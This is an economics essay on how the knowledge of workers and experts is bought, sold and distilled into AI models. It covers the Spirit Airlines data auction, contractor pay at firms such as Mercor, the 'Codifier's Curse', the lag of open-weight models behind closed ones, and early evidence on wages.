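The largest known sale of this kind followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google outbid Mercor, offering $10 million for about 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages and other records. Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) puts the price at about 1.7 cents a message and reports that lenders get paid first and the staff who wrote the messages get nothing. The sale also included 175,658 employee records going back to 1986, so even sharing out the entire $10 million would have yielded only $57 per record.

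The flight attendants' union had some leverage over privacy. Under the original agreement, Google chose and paid the firm that would remove identifying details (Constantin, 2026, *Spirit Airlines data*). The union objected, and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal. Google then agreed to exclude health, drug-testing and disciplinary records, to let an independent assessor chosen with the union review the de-identified data, and not to try to identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The protections are real, but the price stayed at $10 million and none of it went to the staff.

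Removing names also leaves most of what Google wanted. Constantin notes that the process had to preserve the links between records, so that a reader could still follow one matter from document to document. Those links would let a model learn how a dispatcher and a crew planner dealt with a cancelled flight.

Buyers approach individuals too. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, the journalist Jules Roscoe describes being offered $1,000 by the recruitment company Handshake for each set of documents behind a story. Each set had to contain at least fifty documents, so the price was at most $20 a document. Handshake wanted the pitch, notes, interview transcripts, drafts, editor's changes and any later correction, and said it would use such material to test how well AI handles professional work. It called the progression from draft to correction "the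 single most useful thing a newsroom holds for us". Roscoe met with the company out of curiosity but saw no ethical case for selling.

Even a willing reporter might have had little to sell. A newspaper may own its staff's notes and drafts, and people interviewed for a story did not agree to have the transcripts sold to an AI company. Employers face the same difficulty, because a company's chat archive includes messages from customers and suppliers as well as staff.

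### Why sellers cannot simply show what they know

A buyer who has seen a piece of information, unlike one who has toured a house, may no longer need to pay for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. It is worse for data than for a spoken idea because inspecting a file can produce a perfect copy.

Suppose a retired insurance underwriter has ten years of case notes. The notes are worth 100 to a developer if they explain the decisions and nothing if they only record them, and the developer thinks the two are equally likely. Without seeing the notes, the developer values them at 50, so splitting that value equally gives the underwriter 25. If the developer could be sure the notes explained the decisions, the price would be 50. But if the underwriter shows the developer all the notes and the developer can use what it has seen, it can get the full 100 without a deal,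 and the price falls to zero.

An underwriter can show the developer a sample of the notes to prove their quality, but the sample also gives away some of what they teach. Because similar records teach much the same things, the first few cases often teach a model much more than the last few. If a tenth of the notes proved their quality and taught the developer 40 of the 100 they were worth, the rest would be worth 60 and sell for 30. The underwriter would still get 5 more than without showing the sample.

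Sellers who know that their data is good may not accept a price based on the average. If they leave the market, the average quality falls and so does the next offer, as the economist George Akerlof described for used cars in 1970. The quality of company data varies a lot. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which buys such data to build practice tasks for AI agents, said that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. No company has published tests comparing training on such records with the alternatives, so even buyers may be guessing at what the data is worth.

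A confidentiality agreement can stop a buyer from keeping the files, but it is much harder to prove that someone didn't use a method they read about. Copyright has the same limit, because it protects the wording of the notes and not the underwriting method. The inspection problem is therefore most serious for know-how, which is what a developer most wants from an expert. Handshake's minimum of fifty documents and three file types may be a response to this problem, because a buyer can check both without reading the notes.

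Inspection can't settle the legal position either, because a buyer who reads every message still doesn't know whether the seller had permission from everyone who wrote one. Brokers can check the rights, test the data and vouch for it, which gives them a strong position between buyers and sellers. An independent laboratory like the one the Data Leverage Blog proposed could test experts' records without showing them to the developer, if both sides trusted it.

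### What a large payment shows

A developer may pay to end a lawsuit, so a price of $250 million or $1.5 billion does not prove that developers value people's knowledge. Suppose a developer has already copied a publisher's books and has a one-in-five chance of owing 100 in damages, and each side would spend 10 on lawyers. On average, going to court would cost the developer 30, and the publisher would gain 10. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off, and one that splits the benefit equally would be 20, however much the books improved the model.

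Anthropic's settlement fits this pattern. US law allows courts to award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work when infringement is deliberate, so damages for 500,000 books could range from $375 million to $75 billion. The settlement paid about $3,000 a book, much the same for an obscure novel as for a standard work on surgery. The amounts would have differed if the parties had tried to measure what each book taught.

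Licences for future use are harder to interpret, because a contract often ends a dispute and grants access at the same time. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. News Corp signed with OpenAI a few months after *The New York Times* sued OpenAI. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the *Times* before it sells shares to the public. If he is right, the coming share sale might raise the price OpenAI pays, even if the value of the newspaper's reporting stays the same.

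News Corp's contract with Meta is better evidence that access has value of its own. Meta had already won the *Kadrey* case when it agreed to pay up to $50 million a year. The ruling was narrow, so Meta may still have feared other lawsuits, but a copy of old articles could not provide each day's new reporting.

The Spirit auction is the clearest evidence that buyers value workplace knowledge. Google could not have scraped the private messages from the web, and it owed the airline nothing for past copying. Mercor also bid, so at least two buyers thought the records were worth millions. They did not have to find out what any one pilot or scheduler knew, because the bankrupt company owned all the records as a single collection.

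An intermediary's power affects both how much is paid and who receives it. Reddit's users generally keep the copyright in their posts, but Google needs Reddit's permission for reliable access to all the posts together. Kelly describes a similar gap between big publishers, which have lawyers, and mid-sized ones, which don't. A mid-sized trade magazine might be the only regular source on dairy machinery and still get a worse deal than a national newspaper whose stories a dozen rivals also cover.

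## Experts paid to teach models

AI labs also pay experts to produce new training material, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas class as commissioning. These experts know they are training a model, and they receive the money themselves, unlike most people whose work was included in the big licensing deals. They should therefore be the contributors best able to bargain.

### What a task involves

Contractors used to spend most of their time labelling images or screening content. Labs now ask professionals to review AI-generated work, demonstrate how they approach a problem or evaluate a model's responses, according to Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026). Many write rubrics, scoring guides that list what a good answer must contain. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens this to designing the bar exam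 for human lawyers.

Suppose a lab wants its model to advise tenants who face eviction. A housing lawyer writes a realistic request and checks that the current model handles it badly, since the lab learns little from a question the model can already answer. The lawyer then writes a rubric for grading answers, which might give two points for identifying the deadline to reply and deduct one for citing a repealed law. Some projects also ask for an ideal answer and the reasoning behind it. During training, the model attempts the request many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt against the rubric, and the lab adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

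Programming needs fewer expert-written rubrics, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. No such test exists for a legal letter, so the lab pays lawyers to write a rubric for scoring one. It pays them for the hours they spend writing, but it can keep using the rubric long after they finish.

Other projects simulate whole workplaces. A team of bankers or consultants gets email accounts and calendars, plays the staff of an invented company, and produces a hundred or more documents about one business decision. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails.

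### Between the lab and the expert

Labs usually buy this work through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. The intermediary recruits the experts as independent contractors, often after an AI interview, and assigns and checks their tasks. Experts often don't know which lab they are working for, and their contracts forbid them to name it if they find out. They also typically sign over the rights to what they write.

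Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe the usual price as the expert's hourly rate plus an extra charge for the platform. Mercor's finances give a rough idea of the size of that charge. Data Phoenix's *mercor raises 350m at 10b valuation* reported that in late 2025 the company was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day and expected to reach $500 million in annual revenue. At $1.5 million a day, payments made only on weekdays would total $390 million a year, or 78 percent of that revenue, while payments made every day would exceed it. Most of the clients' money probably reaches the experts, but the figures are too imprecise to calculate the exact share.

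Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later and $2 billion in June 2026. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's revenue over a full year. Customers spent $614 million in the first half of 2026, including the money Mercor passed on to experts. Mercor then raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in November (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The investors own a share of Mercor's future earnings, which contractors do not get through their hourly pay.

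Some experts are valuable largely because of where they used to work. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports Foody's claim that companies don't want to give AI labs the data needed to automate their business, so the labs hire former employees who understand how those companies operate. If a bank refuses to sell its records, its former analysts can charge more for what they know, but sharing it makes the bank's refusal less effective. The analysts may face legal trouble if they pass on confidential details along with their general know-how.

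### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Headlines in October 2026 reported an advertised rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) took the figure from a Bloomberg report that also gave rates for physicists and software engineers. An earlier Bloomberg report, summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, found higher offers at Surge AI. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports an average hourly rate of $110 at Mercor in October 2026, compared with the $85 that Data Phoenix reported a year earlier.

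| Work | Dollars an hour | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, Surge AI | Up to 1,000 | November 2025 | Advertised |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to 400 | October 2026 | Advertised |
| Condensed matter physicists | Up to 170 | October 2026 | Advertised |
| Software engineers | Up to 120 | October 2026 | Advertised |
| Medical secretaries, film directors and private detectives, Mercor | 20 to 185 | November 2025 | Advertised |
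| Mercor contractors | 110 | October 2026 | Reported average |
| Mercor contractors | 85 | Late 2025 | Reported average |

A high hourly rate can still produce a small income. Split evenly among the 30,000 contractors Mercor had in late 2025, $1.5 million a day is $50 each. At $85 an hour, that is about 35 minutes of work a day, or roughly four hours a week. Many contractors want only a few hours. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a hospital paediatrician who logged ten a week. But others depend on the work. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter describes a project that was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months. She got 10 hours a week for two weeks, or 20 hours instead of more than 160. At $100 an hour, that would be $2,000 rather than more than $16,000.

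Mercor's average hourly pay rose from $85 to $110, but this could have happened without anyone getting a raise. If half the hours had paid $60 and half $110, the average would have risen from $85 to $110 when the $60 work stopped. Something like this may well have happened, because labs have been replacing generalists with specialists. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS.

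### Pay cuts and sudden endings

Contractors often describe rates that fall as a project goes on. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. A copywriter whose earlier work had disappeared because of AI took on a harder version of a previous Mercor project for $8 an hour less. On another project, the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

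The way labs develop models explains part of this. A lab that finds its model weak at chemistry orders a batch of material from chemists, then pauses the project to see whether the model improves. It may next want only organic chemists, or nobody. If new instructions make each task slower, the intermediary cuts pay or presses people to work faster, because it has already quoted the lab a price. An excerpt published by Longreads recounts how the screenwriter was hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that even the most elite workers in this market are expendable.

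Intermediaries such as Mercor also depend on a few labs that buy in bulk. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a data breach. Mercor still has income from other clients after such a loss, but a contractor may lose all their income the day a project is cancelled.

Secrecy makes it harder for contractors to use their past work to bargain for higher pay. A lawyer who has written 200 excellent rubrics cannot show them to another platform or say which lab used them, so the lawyer has trouble asking for more than a newcomer gets.

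Workers filed three class actions against Mercor within about six months, including one in December 2025. They argue that Mercor controls them so closely that they are employees, entitled to protections such as overtime pay and a minimum wage. Mercor uses software to monitor contractors' computers while they work, and the $16 rate was below California's minimum wage. Mercor has replied that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. Workers have brought similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale AI moved to settle. In November 2026, the US Labor Department issued a final rule on who counts as an independent contractor, according to the law firm Littler's *Policy Week in Review* (2026), but California has its own test. If the workers win, their pay will be more secure, but they will still have no claim on the models they trained.

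### What a high rate shows

A lab has to pay an expert at least what they could earn elsewhere. If it pays a civil rights attorney $400 for an hour they could bill to a client at $380, the attorney gains only $20 by working for the lab. An unemployed screenwriter who accepts $60 gains the whole $60, despite having far less bargaining power. The attorney can demand $400 because clients will pay nearly as much, so the high rate mainly reflects the market for lawyers. If AI later takes over much of that legal work, the attorney will earn less from clients and won't be able to demand as much from the lab.

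High rates may also partly reflect a shortage of people who can teach a task the model hasn't yet learned. Few people can write a reliable test in condensed matter physics, so a lab in a hurry will pay them well. But the lab will need the physicist again only if the next batch of material isn't enough. One Mercor contractor told the columnist in Advisor Perspectives that they would never make as much money as they were making then.

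A royalty would give the expert a continuing claim on what the model earns. Say the housing lawyer spends 100 hours writing rubrics and can choose between $400 an hour and 0.5 percent of the revenue from the lab's advice service for tenants:

| Total revenue from the service | Fee | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| $8 million | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $40 million | $40,000 | $200,000 |

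If both sides expect revenue of $8 million on average, the two contracts are worth the same at signing, apart from the risk and the wait. A lab with plenty of other lawyers to choose from would offer a low royalty, just as it would offer a low fee. The advantage of the royalty is that the lab still owes the lawyer money by contract after the model has learned, when the lawyer has nothing left to withhold.

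Such a contract would be hard to write and enforce. The lawyer would need to check the lab's accounts, and the royalty would have to cover successor models trained on the first model's outputs. If 300 lawyers each received 0.5 percent of the lab's revenue, the lab would owe 150 percent of it, so the lawyers would have to share a fixed pool and agree on how to divide it. *Le Monde*'s journalists have such a pool, but they had a union to negotiate it. A contractor who needed money immediately would probably take the fee anyway.

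### The Codifier's Curse

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give the name Codifier's Curse to the process by which experts' own work produces the data that automates it. In their theory, the stock of knowledge available to AI systems grows in two ways:

growth in knowledge = research + β × T

T is the time people spend on work that nobody has yet measured or codified, and β, the capture rate, is how efficiently digital systems record what those people do. If β is 0.2, 1,000 hours of expert judgement add 200 units of knowledge. Better recording could raise β to 0.4, so that the same hours add 400 units without any expert agreeing to teach more.

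Models also learn from experts who are not paid to teach them, such as a lawyer who corrects an AI's draft at work or a scientist who publishes a discovery. Experts can charge a premium because they handle unusual cases, but once they solve and record a case, the next model can treat it as routine.

Catalini and colleagues compare the experts' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does best by acting alone but everyone ends up worse off. Take two radiologists with the same skill. Over the coming years, each would earn 100 from it if no model learned it, but only 20 if one did. A lab offers 90 for lessons, which it would pay to one radiologist or split equally between both. In the table, the first radiologist's total comes first:

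| | Second holds back | Second teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 100, 100 | 20, 110 |
| **First teaches** | 110, 20 | 65, 65 |

If the second radiologist holds back, the first gets 110 by teaching and 100 by refusing. If the second teaches, the first gets 65 by teaching and 20 by refusing. Teaching is better either way, and the second radiologist faces the same choice, so both teach and each gets 65 instead of the 100 they would get if both refused. The lab can bring this about because the 90 it pays in total is more than the 80 either radiologist would lose alone, but much less than the 160 they lose together.

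With a smaller fee, the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If the lab offered only 30 in total, a radiologist who taught alone would end up with 50, less than if both refused, so two who trusted each other would both refuse. In a large profession, though, each radiologist would have to trust all the others. A retired radiologist has no later earnings to lose and might accept any fee. Once the others expect someone to accept, they expect to lose the 80 whatever they do, so even a small fee is worth taking.

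### Does the curse hold?

The argument depends on many rival sellers, and Catalini and colleagues reason that the experience a lab needs is rarely unique to one person. Mercor says its network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. That total doesn't show how many could do any particular job. Perhaps only a few dozen people know how one company prices a rare kind of insurance. They might be able to hold out together if they could find one another, but the secrecy in their contracts makes that difficult.

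Experts' bargaining power also depends on whether the knowledge a model has captured stays current. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had steady work writing rubrics for about a year, submitting three or four a week. By late 2025 he struggled to find questions that the models got wrong and submitted one rubric a week at best, and then the project ended. The models had evidently learned what his project was paying for. But this is one person's experience, and knowledge in some fields keeps changing. A tax adviser whose rubrics reflect this year's law may have something new to sell next year.

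The equation treats capture rather crudely, because it assumes that an hour of expert work adds the same amount whatever the AI already knows. The thousandth correction of the same mistake counts as much as the first. This assumption fits poorly with the idea that experts are interchangeable, because if they are, a lab that has learned from one should learn less from the next. If repeated lessons add little, the lab will soon stop paying for them, as the linguist found.

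The best reply to the curse is that experts will continue to have new skills to sell. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Mercor also sells to ordinary companies that adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This could give experts buyers beyond a few large labs. Foody has an obvious interest in this view, but Mercor's revenue supports it. Customers spent about 70 percent more with Mercor in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

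But that spending doesn't have to go to the same people. When the linguist looked for another project, he found requests for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers, and five months later he still had no work. Labs could enter ten new fields and spend more in total every year without hiring anyone twice. In a feature excerpted by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza similarly argues that people take years to develop expertise and will eventually run out of skills to sell.

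Dzieza's point is most convincing for people who no longer practise their profession. A radiologist who still reads scans every day comes across new equipment and rare diseases, and so may have something new to teach next year. A copywriter who started training models because AI had taken over the copywriting no longer learns from new work in this way. The people best placed to keep selling their expertise are therefore often those who still have jobs and need the money least.

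## How quickly distilled expertise becomes cheap

An expert with new knowledge to sell each year can charge well for it only if it stays scarce long enough to earn the buyer money. A scarce skill is commoditized when many suppliers come to offer it at a price near the cost of providing it. How quickly this happens to a skill distilled into AI models depends on how long a model takes to match skilled people on a defined task, how long rival developers take to offer an equally good model, and how long the price takes to fall close to the cost of running one.

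### From human skill to the first model that matches it

OpenAI's GDPval test, released in September 2025, has models produce work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experts compare each model's version with one by an experienced professional, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50 percent. The best model scored just under 50 percent when the test came out and far above that seven months later.

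Each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and requires one finished piece of work. Other tests are closer to a whole job. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own organisation, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models did best on coding and data analysis and fell short at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs AA-Briefcase, which uses complex projects that industry experts built. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose very hard work in fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including finance, law and chip design.

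| Test | Date | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | September 2025 | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| GDPval | April 2026 | 84.9% wins or ties (GPT-5.5) |
| AA-Briefcase | July 2026 | 56% on the scoring guide (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's own work | October 2026 | No model reliably met Epoch's standard |
| GDPx | November 2026 | 12% |

These scores are not on a common scale, so the lower ones don't mean that models got worse. They suggest that AI can do a profession's well-specified tasks long before it can do the whole job. Clients may already like a model's slide decks as much as the ones a consultant sells, but a consultant who decides what a client should investigate has more time before AI can do that work.

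### From the first model to its rivals

Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access to the models. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so once one has a skill, no single company can control the skill's price. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones by taking the best open-weight model's score on a general index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

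The gap looks wider for cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the leaders on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between closed models from March and April. Part of the difference from Raschka's figure is timing, since the comparison came before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, when that model's lag was 64 days. A lag also grows each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

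How far open-weight models trail the frontier also depends on the kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the model was four months behind the frontier on short tasks that each required a particular skill, but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with dozens of steps. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Still, Hong and Burnham found something similar in office work, where open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

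Public tests may also understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident. The longer figure is probably a better guide to when a person's own skill will become widely available, since a client's problem is rarely on a public test.

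Open-weight models' lag behind closed models has not shrunk steadily. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it falling from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. But Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Interconnects predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage from training directly on users' feedback, while open-weight models take over more of the repetitive work.

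Closed rivals can catch up sooner than open-weight ones. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and by early September models from OpenAI and Meta had roughly equalled its score on a coding index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Closed models don't always match each other in professional work. In the GDPval results OpenAI published in April, Anthropic's best model was within five points of GPT-5.5, but Google's was almost 18 points behind.

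This delay limits what a developer will pay for knowledge. Suppose a new skill earns a lab $2 million a month in extra profit until rivals have it, and nothing afterwards. The skill is worth $6 million to the lab if rivals need three months to catch up, and $14 million if they need seven. An expert who was the only possible source and got half the gain could collect $3 million in the first case and $7 million in the second.

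These lags all concern abilities that several developers are trying to build. A model that a hospital trains on its own case notes and uses only on its own wards may have no public equivalent. Its skill can stay scarce for years, which benefits the hospital but may not benefit the doctors who wrote the notes.

### How model distillation passes expertise on

A rival that lacks an expert's records can sometimes learn from a model trained with them. For example, the housing lawyer earned $40,000 for 100 hours of writing rubrics, and the lab's model now gives good advice to tenants. A rival can send that model 10,000 questions about evictions and fine-tune its own model on the questions and answers, without seeing the rubrics or dealing with the lawyer.

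Training on a model's answers is also cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives prices that imply Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $200. If the model also reasoned at length before each answer and the bill came to ten times as much, the rival would still spend only $2,000, a twentieth of the lawyer's fee. It would also have to pay for computing and staff, but it would have needed those to train on the lawyer's own work too.

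Leading developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing so in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer that can prove a breach can close accounts or sue. The lawyer is not a party to those terms, so even a clear breach would not entitle the lawyer to anything.

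This kind of copying has limits. The rival's model learns only how the original answers the questions put to it, mistakes included, and may fail on cases nobody thought to ask about. Someone at the rival has to know enough housing law to write good questions and spot bad answers. A company can also keep a specialised model behind its own login, where competitors can't query it. But if developers sell the skill to the public, a lab that refuses to pay an expert may only need to wait until another company pays one, then copy that company's model.

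### From several suppliers to running cost

A new AI model can have a higher price than its predecessor even as the cost of a given level of ability falls. GPT-6 Astra's list price was 2.5 times that of OpenAI's previous model, but Astra matched Claude Fable 5's coding score at less than half the cost per task because it used far fewer tokens. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on a general-knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

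AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both of two models could always solve, which gives a cleaner measure than token prices:

| Level of ability | Earlier model | Later model | Time between them | Fall in cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks both always solved | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 4 months | 60% |
| Cyber tasks both always solved | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | 5 months | 98% |
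| Same score on a coding index | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 months | More than 50% |

The comparison somewhat favours the cheaper models because it leaves out tasks that only the more expensive one could solve. It also uses advertised prices, and nobody outside the companies knows how close these are to the cost of running the models. But any company with suitable computers can offer the same open-weight model for less, so a seller can't keep its price far above running cost for long.

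Releasing a model's weights does not immediately make it cheap to use. The open-weights model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only slightly higher on a general index. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model used 150 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 87 million for a typical model, so its answers cost more than one would expect from its price per token.

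Falling prices are a problem for contributors even if they negotiated a share of the revenue. Suppose the housing lawyer has a royalty of 0.5 percent on a service that charges tenants $20 a case at first and $1 a year later. The royalty drops from 10 cents a case to half a cent, so the lawyer earns as much as before only if the service handles twenty times as many cases. A fixed fee paid at the start doesn't carry this risk.

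### What the call-centre assistant did to its best teachers

A skill can also become cheaper inside one company, without any rival. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied this in *Generative AI at Work*, which examined the call-centre assistant that had learned from the best agents. The company sells business software, and its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer small firms' technical questions by chat. The developer built the assistant on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on the company's past conversations, marking which had gone well and which came from top performers. As agents typed, the assistant suggested replies and relevant documents, which they could ignore.

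The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had just received it with agents who were still waiting. This comparison separates the assistant's effect from changes that affected everyone, such as a busy season. Their data covered 5,172 agents.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, but the gains varied greatly. An earlier version of the paper put the gain for new and less skilled agents at 34 percent. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. When the software failed, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they started using it, so they had learned something themselves. The assistant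 helped most with moderately rare problems, which an agent seldom saw but the training data still covered.

The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents had little to gain because the AI's recommendations resembled what they already did. They also ask whether workers should be paid for the data they provide, since the best agents contribute the most to such a system and benefit the least from it.

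The study measured output, not wages, but its figures show how a top agent's position could weaken. Suppose the top agent resolves three problems an hour and a newcomer resolves two. A 34 percent gain raises the newcomer to about 2.7. Replacing the top agent with a newcomer would then reduce output by about 0.3 problems an hour instead of one, so the top agent would have much less to bargain with despite being just as productive as before.

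This was one company with complete records of the work, and the model is now very old. A newer one would probably capture more.

### Why automation can raise or lower pay

The assistant made the hard part of the job easier for beginners. Other tools remove the easy part, which has the opposite effect on pay. Suppose half of each job at a tax office is typing in figures, which a hundred people in town can do, and half is judging difficult deductions, which ten can do. If software does the typing, the office needs fewer people, but only those ten are qualified, so their pay rises. If software judges the deductions instead, a hundred people can do the remaining work and pay falls.

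Autor and Thompson (2025) tested this idea in *Expertise*, using four decades of data on American occupations. Wages rose and employment fell where automation removed the less expert tasks. The opposite happened where it removed the more expert ones, because more people could now do the job. For example, computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left with more demanding problems and better pay, while the work that remained for inventory clerks required less expertise and paid less.

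Acemoglu and colleagues use the term expertise-levelling for technology that lets less skilled workers do what used to require an expert. It can greatly benefit newcomers and customers while eroding the premium experts earn for being scarce. Their test of whether a skill is both scarce and necessary helps explain why two people in the same profession can fare differently. A lawyer who spends most of the day summarising documents may lose work to the same model that frees a trial lawyer to take more cases.

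The same task can be the easy part of one job and the hard part of another. Translating a contract is routine for an international lawyer but the core of a legal translator's work, so knowing that a model can translate contracts is not enough to predict how either person's pay will change.

### Early evidence from wages

If AI makes textbook knowledge cheap, employers might pay less for years of schooling and more for practice. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) looked for this shift in *Practice Makes Perfect*, using US survey data on hourly pay from 2018 to June 2026. They used a 2021 index of AI exposure to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers and waiters. They measured how the extra pay that goes with a year of schooling or experience changed in each group after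 ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

In the exposed occupations, the pay premium associated with each additional year of schooling fell from about 7.5 percent to about 6.9 percent, while in the least exposed occupations it stayed at 1.7 percent. After adjusting for other differences, Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate the relative fall at 0.55 log points, or roughly 0.55 percentage points. For a worker with four extra years of education, that amounts to about 2 percent of pay.

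The change in the reward for experience depended on career stage. About three years into a career, the reward for another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points. At fifteen years it did not clearly change, and at twenty-five it fell by 0.12. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI supplies knowledge that can be written down, which makes judgement gained through practice more valuable, especially early on, when people learn fastest. Later in a career, some of what a person knows belongs to older tools and routines that AI has made obsolete.

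The schooling result is the more secure of the two. There was no sign of it before ChatGPT's release, and it held up when Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a different measure of exposure to AI. The early-career gain became much weaker with that measure. The late-career decline may have begun before ChatGPT, since the test for an earlier trend was close to the usual threshold for significance.

Missing data on high earners is a further difficulty. The survey does not report the exact pay of the best-paid workers, who make up 11.5 percent of the exposed group, and the method of masking it changed in 2023. The return to schooling fell by only 0.09 log points when the researchers used the government's substitute figures for these workers, but by 0.53 when they applied the pre-2023 limit on reported pay to every year. The second approach is more convincing because the substitute figures give every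 top earner in a month the same pay, which hides any effect of schooling among them.

Changes in who gets hired can also skew the data. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites research in which employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to others, and another study in which companies that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent. If employers now hire only the strongest beginners, those beginners may earn more as they gain experience even though practice itself is worth no more than before.

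The call-centre results seem to show the opposite, since the assistant made a few months of experience matter less. This is probably because it was trained on skilled agents' conversations in the same job. A general chatbot mostly offers what is already in books and on websites, so practical judgement stays scarce. If this explanation is right, the early-career gain could reverse in occupations where employers record the work and train models on it.

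So far, the effects on total pay look modest, and the price of AI answers has fallen many times faster than the pay of the people who used to supply such answers. In exposed occupations, a worker with sixteen years of schooling and fifteen of experience earned about 3 percent less than the trend in other jobs would predict. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, which linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 1 percent.

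### A cheap answer and a cheap service

One reason for the difference is that clients often pay for representation and accountability as well as an answer. Suppose a housing lawyer charges $200 an hour and spends five hours on an eviction case, four on research and drafting and one in court. A model can do the research and drafting for $2, but the lawyer still needs half an hour to check the work and an hour in court. The tenant's bill falls from $1,000 to about $300. It can't fall to $2 while the court requires a licensed lawyer and someone has to be responsible for a missed deadline.

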